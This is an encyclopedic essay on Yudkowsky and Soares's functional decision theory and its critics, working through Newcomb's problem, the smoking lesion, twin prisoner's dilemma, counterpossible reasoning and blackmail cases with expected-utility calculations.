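# Functional Decision Theory: Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal and its reception

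## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the two standard theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They hold that an agent's reasoning computes a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. They also hold that she should choose the act that would lead to the best expected outcome if the function returned it.

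Functional decision theory competes with two older theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news for the agent. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The two usually recommend the same act, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes. Their recommendations differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, and the best-known such case involves a predictor.

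### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The contents of box B can no longer change, and the agent knows all this.

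| | Forecast: one-boxing (box B full) | Forecast: two-boxing (box B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dollars here stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome. Both theories tell her to maximise expected utility: for each act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. They disagree about which probability belongs in the sum. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state of the world given the act:

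EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

In this formula a is an act, s is a state of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s holds, and the sum runs over all the states. P(s | a), the probability of s given a, equals the probability that both hold divided by the probability of a. (If the agent is certain that she will not do a, the division is by zero and EDT has no value to offer for a. So the theory needs an agent with some doubt about what she will do.) For Newcomb's problem the sums are:

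One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for EDT's value of one-boxing, but they give the correct $990,000 when they work through FDT.) With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

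CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one. Philosophers have formulated it in several ways, and the one that matters here comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

The expression do(Act = a) stands for an intervention: setting one variable of a model by hand and updating only what depends on it. To apply it, the agent first draws a graph of what causes what. In Newcomb's problem her predisposition influences both her act and the predictor's forecast, the forecast fixes the contents of box B, and the act and the contents together fix her payout. She then sets the act to "one-box", ignores the arrow that runs into it from her predisposition, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. Only the payout does. Ordinary conditioning would have carried the news back up the graph, from her act to her predisposition and from there across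 to the box. The intervention blocks that route, so the chance that box B is full keeps whatever value p it had before:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For every value of p, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, so CDT recommends two-boxing. But a good predictor will foresee this choice, so followers of CDT usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000, while followers of EDT usually leave with $1 million.

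Defenders of two-boxing often argue from dominance. One act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the state of the world. In the table, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But this kind of reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance needs states that are independent of the act, and as Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories*, the two camps mean different things by "independent". Causal theorists require only that the act not cause the state, and the choice does not affect what is in box B. Evidential theorists require that the act be no evidence about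 the state, and with a 99% accurate predictor it is very strong evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory of expected utility has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between them. That seems right, since the table is persuasive only to someone who already accepts comparing its rows one column at a time.

### The smoking lesion

EDT agents earn more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, favours CDT. In this problem, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth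 $1,000,000.

In the simplest model, smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and refraining is a sure sign of its absence. EDT then values refraining at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and smoking at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent refrains. CDT evaluates each option by intervening on the act. Neither the lesion nor the cancer lies downstream of the act, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead whatever her chance of survival. Most people side with CDT here, because an agent who refrains gives up a pleasure without improving her health. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defence of FDT, borrow a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis to criticise EDT for endorsing "an irrational policy of managing the news".

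Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, preferred a version about chewing gum because everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer. In this version, 90% of gum-chewers die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of other people. A second study then finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum is protective in both groups, but learning that a friend has started would still be alarming because it would suggest that the friend has the gene.

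Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. A lesion can affect a deliberate choice only through the agent's desires. If she notices a craving to smoke, she already has the bad news, and she learns nothing more by smoking. An EDT agent with enough self-knowledge will therefore smoke. The same reasoning leads her to two-box, so the defence makes EDT agree with CDT about smoking but loses the million in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede more about the example's weakness than they need to. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. The agent in the story must therefore be surrounded, without knowing it, by people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", keep it for its historical importance, and base their case against EDT on a blackmail problem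 to which the tickle defence does not apply.

### Are they the same problem?

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the distinction between the evidential and causal theories much of its standard form. They also held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a case of the lesion type, theirs being about King Solomon and another man's wife. In each, something the agent's act cannot affect has settled whether she gets the large prize. In each, she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000, and taking it is a sign that the large prize is missing. Write "smoke" for "take both boxes" and "dead" for "box B is empty", and one set of sums does for both. It follows, they argued, that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends, or one-box and refrain, as EDT does. This is awkward for anyone who judges agents by how well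 they do, because the agent who does best over both problems one-boxes and smokes. (FDT recommends exactly that pair.)

Causal theorists usually reply that one-boxing is as irrational as refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion, and that the predictor happens to pay people who do it. Lewis gave the classic statement of this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* in 1981. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

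Lewis did not think this would move his opponents, and he called the dispute a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on the million will go to whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns. If the agent believes the announcement, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT recommends it. EDT would then both condemn and recommend the same choice, which is impossible. An evidential theorist can therefore never foresee a rich reward for a choice she counts as irrational, and she may consistently deny that Newcomb's problem offers one.

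Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, allowed that this defence gives causal theorists a consistent explanation of why they end up poorer, but found it unsatisfying as an answer to the complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a predictor could reward any foolish rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but deny that Newcomb's predictor does anything similar. The alphabetical predictor pays only people who decide by that rule, not those who pick the same option for another reason, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will predictably take one box, for whatever reason. They add that "it rewards irrationality" may explain why a theory already known to be bad sometimes does well, but begs the question against a new theory whose rationality is at issue. This answers the charge that the problem is rigged against a method of reasoning, but not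 the two-boxer's main claim, that by the time she chooses the million is either there or not.

Nozick, himself a two-boxer, had asked one-boxers what difference between the two kinds of case could justify following dominance in one but not the other. Yudkowsky gave a preliminary answer based on CDT's own standards. Suppose a CDT agent can bind himself in advance to a choice, which he will later carry out without reconsidering. If he can bind himself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, he will do so, because the binding will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. On the 99% figures, this raises his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so he would pay up to $979,000 for it. But if he is offered the chance to bind himself to refrain from smoking before any cancer has developed, he will decline, because he would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure without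 improving his chance of survival. If the two problems had the same structure, a CDT agent ought to treat the two offers alike.

The argument succeeds against the claim that only our intuitions distinguish the cases, because a predictor, unlike a lesion, responds to facts about how the agent will choose. Whether it supports one-boxing is less clear, because a causal theorist can accept every step. The reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box, since the disposition affects the prediction and the act comes too late to do so. On this view, someone who failed to cultivate the disposition should take both boxes and regret the failure. The remaining dispute is whether an agent who never had the chance to bind herself should act as though she had.

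### Forerunners of the theory

Before 2017, several philosophers had already proposed judging an act by the disposition, deliberation or plan behind it. David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that a disposition to choose is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he judged acts by the style of deliberation that leads to them, and styles of deliberation by how well life goes for the people who follow them. In 2006, Gary Drescher contributed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Meacham argued against the common defence that a theory is not at fault when it brings disaster only on agents who cannot commit themselves in advance. His own "cohesive" theory has the agent follow the plan that her initial probabilities would have favoured, whether or not she ever committed herself to it.

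Spohn was a convinced two-boxer for decades, until the complaint that irrationality gets the rewards began to sound "self-pitying" to him. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he argued that CDT itself supports one-boxing if the causal graph represents the agent's decision separately from her act. The decision is a state of mind that may be in place well before she reaches the boxes, and it causes both the act and the forecast. Spohn thought Newcomb's problem was like a smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Someone in that case should not smoke, though she should if a gene causes both the desire and the cancer. He admitted that the weak part of his account was the idea that an agent could have been committed all along to a choice she has never considered.

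The most direct ancestors come from online discussion among people interested in AI. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) imagined a program choosing its own output. Any other program that runs this program, or a logical equivalent of it, will behave according to that output, so the program should choose the output whose logical consequences it prefers. Dai's program does not revise its probabilities after an observation, and the proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai wrote the post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own theory. Yudkowsky set out that theory the following year as timeless decision theory. It adds to the causal graph a variable for the abstract output of the agent's computation, and treats the decision as setting that variable. An agent following the theory one-boxes in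 Newcomb's problem and chews the gum.

MIRI's interest in these problems was practical. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that a smarter-than-human system would face situations its programmers had neither tested nor imagined, where a poor decision could be catastrophic. To trust such a system, its builders would need to know why its way of deciding chooses good actions, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that neither EDT nor CDT could explain this.

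## How functional decision theory works, and where its definition is incomplete

FDT takes into account more correlations than CDT, which ignores any that the agent's act does not cause, but fewer than EDT, which ignores none. Yudkowsky and Soares use a relation they call subjunctive dependence to determine which correlations count, and they explain it with an example of two calculators.

### Subjunctive dependence

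Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, though neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same sum. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, each calculator's behaviour subjunctively depends on the function that both compute. The possibility of a malfunction weakens this dependence but doesn't eliminate it.

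Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth share a good deal of history, but if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree just as well. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidence doesn't count, because changing one thing would not have changed the other. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the Tokyo one.

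The relation matters to a choice when somebody else computes the agent's decision function. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two reason in the same way and know it. A CDT agent notes that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects, the twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent treats the two choices as one output appearing in two rooms. If the output is "cooperate" she gets $1,000,000, and if it is "defect" she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. (So does an EDT agent, because cooperating is good news about the twin.)

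The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a twin in place of the predictor, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor's accurate model of the agent's decision function is in effect her twin.

### The formula

Written over outcomes, CDT and FDT differ in one place:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Act = a)) × u(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(o)

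Here o is an outcome and u(o) its utility, P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is her graph of what depends on what. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act and recalculates whatever the act causes, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function and recalculates whatever depends on that output, including other people's copies and models of that function. The theories also treat observations differently, which matters once the agent has seen what a predictor did. The expression FDT(P, G) stands for an output the FDT agent has not yet worked out, so her model refers to the calculation she is performing. This self-reference is harmless, because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

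In Newcomb's problem, her graph has one arrow from the function's output to her act and another from the output to the forecast, which determines the contents of box B. Setting the output to "one-box" therefore makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 0.01. The expected payoffs are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but in EDT they come from the correlation between act and forecast alone.

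The calculation does not require the choice to change the forecast retroactively. One arrow runs from the function to the act and another from the function to the forecast, but none runs from the act to the forecast. The agent accepts that the money is already in the box or absent from it, and she may be 99% sure that it is there. She still does not take both boxes, because to imagine two-boxing she has to imagine her function returning "two-box", and an accurate model of the function would have returned that as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two-boxer's reasoning, which changes the act and keeps the forecast, to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 still equals 7336.

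The comparison assumes that she can ask about the function instead of the act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often conflate the two questions. If the box in front of her is empty, the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that she would get an empty box. Schwarz wants them to drop claims to the contrary and say openly that FDT evaluates a different supposition.

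### The smoking lesion, step by step

The smoking lesion problem needs a different graph, because the cancer does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. To make the problem more exact, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes what the agent wants, so that smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and costs her $1 if she doesn't. She therefore has one of two utility functions. Because her goals are an input to her reasoning, she is also computing one of two decision functions, and she cannot tell which.

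An agent who has the lesion assigns probability p to having it, and probability q to smoking if she were computing the other function. She sets the output of the function she is actually computing to "smoke" and then to "refrain", and neither setting changes p. If she has the lesion, this output determines her act, and her 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000. If she does not, the other function determines her act, and her 99% chance of escaping cancer is worth $990,000.

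Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

All the terms cancel except p × $1,000, which favours smoking. The right value of q is 0, since someone whom smoking would leave slightly worse off will refrain. With p = 0.5, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000, so she smokes. The $500 advantage is half of what CDT would give, because she thinks it only 50% likely that this function controls her act.

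The problem awkwardly requires her to choose without knowing her own desires. Ellery Eells objected to this feature, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree and advise philosophers to abandon the problem. Under the tickle defence, she learns from a craving that she has the lesion. EDT then values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $10,000, so she smokes. FDT now gives the same figures, because p has become 1. The smoking lesion is therefore weak evidence for preferring FDT to EDT. But it does show that an agent can one-box without having to give up smoking, which Gibbard and Harper had denied.

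### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

In both examples the verdict came from a graph that Yudkowsky and Soares drew by hand, and they have no general method for drawing one. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function returns "one-box", there is no possible world in which it returns "two-box" on the same input, yet she must consider what would follow if it did. A "what if" that supposes something logically or mathematically impossible is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They also show that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used some other function. Newcomb's predictor modelled the function she really has, so to keep the prediction in step with her act she must still imagine that function returning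 something it does not return.

Schwarz doubts that anyone can do this coherently. The most familiar impossible suppositions in mathematics occur in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive an absurdity. In such proofs, whatever follows mathematically from the supposition counts as what would be the case. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

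His second argument is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While she supposes that her function returns "two-box", she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, since she could not calculate without it. But basic arithmetic entails that the function returns "one-box", so she is certain of some premises but not of what they entail, which violates the laws of probability. This also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT inherits the philosopher James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic rules about preference and belief. The theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent when an agent supposes something.

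Schwarz also asks whether the function, if it had returned something else in this problem, would still return what it does in other problems. If not, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares do not instead use the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is true of some people and false of others but contradicts no mathematics.

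Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would hold if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only enough of this skill to judge how a predictor's forecast would change with her output. Until someone explains how such reasoning works, she can take the dependency graph as an input, just as a CDT agent takes a causal graph.

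Mathematicians working on an unproved conjecture are a less helpful precedent than they seem, because they do not know whether the conjecture or its negation is impossible, whereas an FDT agent may be nearly certain of her own output and must still suppose the opposite. Supplying the graph helps more. An intervention cuts a variable off from whatever determines it, so the model stays coherent as long as it leaves the output open and omits the arithmetic that settles it. This answers Schwarz's second argument within the model, but it does not show which arrows to include.

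William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks the natural ways of filling this gap make things worse. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, he argues, so the nearest world in which a mathematical truth failed might have no atoms and nothing of value, whichever box the agent took. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in comments on the essay. He cited logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything they entail. He wrote that it answers much of the complaint about incoherence, but so far yields only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's than to the one FDT needs. He called the remaining difficulty grave and would count it as damning if any rival theory could escape it, but he doubts that one can. In his view physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent who asks what would happen if she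 acted differently also supposes something mathematically false. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that one can ask what follows from a sudden change in a physical system's state without supposing any false mathematics.

### Which predictors depend on the agent?

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, one would still have to know which forecasts depend on the agent's function. MacAskill argues that hardly any forecasts do. A predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or how the agent has behaved before. She might have painted the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. None of these methods involves running the agent's algorithm or anything like it. On the most natural reading, FDT would treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.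 If FDT's defenders say the forecast depends on the agent's algorithm anyway, nobody can check that claim, and MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note".

*Cheating Death in Damascus* contains two statements, in tension with each other, about when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. In one, Levinstein and Soares say that a reliable predictor's decision depends on the algorithm's output "regardless of the means he employs", even if he only looks up the agent's movements in an accurate appointment book. In the other, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor uses only eye colour. They say that here the prediction does not depend on her algorithm, so she should take both boxes. Yet a predictor who is right about 99% of blue-eyed people is reliable in the ordinary sense.

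The two statements are consistent if "reliable" means that the predictor would have been right whatever the agent's function had output. The appointment book passes that test, but the eye-colour method does not. However, applying the test requires already knowing what subjunctively depends on the agent's function, so the test cannot be used to find that out. Levinstein and Soares suggest that the agent can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. This works in their example because, once she knows her eye colour and the predictor's method, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. But an EDT agent would also two-box for that reason, so the example does not distinguish FDT from EDT. If she did not know her eye colour, her choice would be evidence about the forecast, and EDT would recommend one-boxing. FDT would presumably still recommend two-boxing,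 and the conditional probabilities alone would not explain why.

Demski has some sympathy with MacAskill here and thinks FDT may two-box more often than it should, but he denies that one-boxing is right against every predictor who beats chance. He also thinks weak dependence is possible. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent among them could regard those readers as choosing along with her, which may or may not be enough to change the prediction. MacAskill responds to Demski's general concession by saying that the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

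### Small changes and sameness of algorithms

In a related objection, MacAskill imagines a series of cases that differ by tiny physical changes. At one end, a physical condition, like the lesion, makes people one-box and also puts money in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. At the other end, the condition works through a person who inspects it and fills the box for anyone it will cause to one-box. Here FDT's defenders would presumably recommend one-boxing. The closer a case is to the first, the less the intermediary understands of what she is doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that one of these tiny changes should reverse the recommendation.

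Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has thresholds, since a small change in the odds can reverse CDT's advice too. This reply works if the agent can be unsure about dependence, which Levinstein and Soares's full formula allows by letting her assign probabilities to several graphs. On the Newcomb figures, one-boxing gains her $979,000 if the forecast depends on her output and costs her $1,000 if it does not, so she should one-box once the probability of dependence passes about 0.1%. The two options are worth the same at that point, so the switch is no stranger than any other. But if dependence is all or nothing, and she knows every physical fact about the case, the value of one-boxing still jumps by nearly a million dollars at some point in the series.

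MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the machine computes the negative of each sum, a different algorithm. If the foreigners read an unmarked number as negative, the machine runs our algorithm in another notation. Nothing in the machine itself determines which reading is right. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how we choose to interpret symbols. Allowing any workable mapping from physical states to steps of a computation doesn't help, because some process in the US economy might then count as running the agent's decision function, and she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

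The minus signs alone are a weak objection, because anyone who knows the rule can work out one display from the other. The economy is a harder case, because excluding it requires a principled limit on mappings. Demski agrees that a good account must exclude it, and that this is one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that he needs facts about computation anyway, to say which organisms are suffering, but this argument will persuade only people who already think that minds are computations.

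### The 2026 exchange

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog restated the case in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post's main charge is that FDT is incomplete. A real predictor's algorithm is never exactly the same as the agent's, so FDT needs an account of how one function would change if a different function did. The blogger sees no fact that could settle this and concludes that FDT doesn't determine the right choice even in Newcomb's problem.

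One repair is to judge each possible output by how well off the agent would expect to be on learning that her algorithm returns it. According to the post, this turns FDT into a form of EDT, which refrains from smoking because a tendency to smoke is bad news. The post also rejects a version that counts only the effects on other algorithms. Suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them likelier to smoke. Under this version, the agent should still not smoke, though nothing she does affects the check. The post describes two more problems that would remain even if FDT were fully defined. First, FDT would treat two equally accurate predictors differently because of their methods. Second, whether two people run the same algorithm sometimes seems to depend on what they choose. Suppose someone identical to the agent until the moment of choice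 defects against her. If she defects too, they were running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. If she cooperates, they were not, which is a reason to defect.

The most developed reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, came days later. It concedes that FDT as stated relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined notion of sameness, and proposes a version that uses neither. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs. For each match, she finds the way of deciding that would give the best result if the other process decided correspondingly, and weights that result by her probability that the match is real. She takes the CDT option if nothing beats it.

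The agent looks for matches by ordinary means. Identical code on two machines is an easy case. With an unfamiliar system, she can try many inputs and see whether it ever diverges from her, and she can test a self-declared predictor with randomised trials. The foreign calculator matches ours once its symbols are relabelled, so she doesn't have to ask what its minus sign "really" means. Nobody has found a match between a person and the US economy that the person could use. Her nationality does not vary with how she decides, so she two-boxes against MacAskill's nationality-based predictor, and she smokes in the lesion problem for the same reason. The post accepts more sudden reversals than MacAskill described. The agent two-boxes against a crude predictor and one-boxes against a simulator. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

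This is more definite, but the recommended choice now depends on what a particular agent manages to discover, so two agents facing the same boxes may rightly choose differently. The third step also still relies on the disputed supposition. Tests can show that two processes have agreed on many inputs, but each has only one output on the input at hand, and the agent still has to suppose that if she chose differently, the other process would also give a different output.

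Researchers have done more formal work on programs that can examine one another. In research that Moshe Tennenholtz began in 2004, players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. At first, the programs had to be identical to cooperate, but in 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues built programs that cooperate without identical code. Demski points to a related toy model, modal UDT, in which an agent's possible outcomes are those consistent with what it can prove. In these settings, logic supplies the connections that Yudkowsky and Soares put into their graphs by hand. Nobody has extended the method to a human predictor who is a good judge of character.

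Other defenders reply that CDT is no better founded. It too takes its graph as given, as Yudkowsky noted in 2010, and attempts to define an intervention tend to rely on the idea of cause they were meant to explain. These foundations are still under discussion. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, compares the basis of his causal graphs with that of a rival framework by the statistician Philip Dawid. But FDT has the more serious problem, because it lacks a method for learning its graph. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit Pearl with a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and say that no such account exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Demski suspects that the ordinary methods might pick up some of this dependence anyway. A robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself could find it easier to infer that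 it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. He concedes that learning a graph this way would be accidental rather than principled.

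## Blackmail and other choices made after seeing what a predictor did

In the problems so far, the agent chose without knowing what the predictor had done. FDT's most disputed advice is for agents who do know, and it follows from how the theory handles observations. An EDT or CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees, so her expected utility calculation excludes the worlds in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent still counts those worlds. Her decision function returns an act for each possible observation, and she uses what she observes to identify which of these outputs she is now setting. She then evaluates that output using the probabilities she had before the observation.

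### Transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on finding both boxes full. Suppose she does find them full. CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and tell her to take both. FDT asks what her function should return for the input "full". Yudkowsky and Soares keep the predictor's 99% accuracy. If she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, the values are:

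One-box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-box on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000. In the second sum, 99% of the probability is on worlds where box B is empty, even though she can see the million.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. She considers death as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her there. An FDT agent pays, because the expected loss in the desert is $10,990 for an agent who would pay (a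 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of death) and $990,000 for one who would not.

Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since the Newcomb problem emphasizes the money left behind and the hitchhiker problem emphasizes dying of thirst. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying a rescuer. This weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT, because someone who pays out of gratitude has a reason to pay that doesn't come from any decision theory.

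### The termite letter

XOR blackmail, devised by Soares and Fallenstein, is named after the logical "exclusive or". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty learns whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it has sent the letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

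For an EDT agent, paying is now proof that the house is sound, and refusing is proof of termites. She compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. A CDT agent holds her probability of termites fixed, whatever it is, so paying only makes her $1,000 poorer. An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons from before the letter came. If p is the probability she then gave to termites, her expected losses are:

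Pay on receiving the letter: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refuse on receiving the letter: p × $1,000,000

If the probability p of termites is 10%, an agent who pays loses $100,900 on average, and one who refuses loses $100,000. An agent who pays gets the letter only when her house has no termites, so her payments never prevent any damage. The tickle defence, which lets EDT give the right answer in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help here, because an EDT agent pays even when she already knows that she will.

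An evidential theorist can correctly answer that, among people who receive such a letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. An FDT agent can count paying as a mistake only by including the cases in which no letter came, and a critic can ask why those cases matter to someone who has received one. Under CDT, paying is a mistake even without including those cases, so XOR blackmail is a better argument against EDT than it is for FDT.

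### Refusing with the letter in hand

CDT and FDT disagree about a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim learns by letter that the program is running.

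CDT and EDT both tell her to give up $1,000 to save $1,000,000. FDT tells her to refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would not have started the program. If the blackmailer is fallible, let e be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The expected losses are then:

Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

FDT therefore refuses when e is below 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the threatened loss, and pays when e is above it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09% and refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses, even though receiving the letter means the blackmailer has misjudged her. (They add that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing at 0.011% costs only $110.) If a blackmailer threatens everyone without predicting anything, e is 100% and the FDT agent pays.

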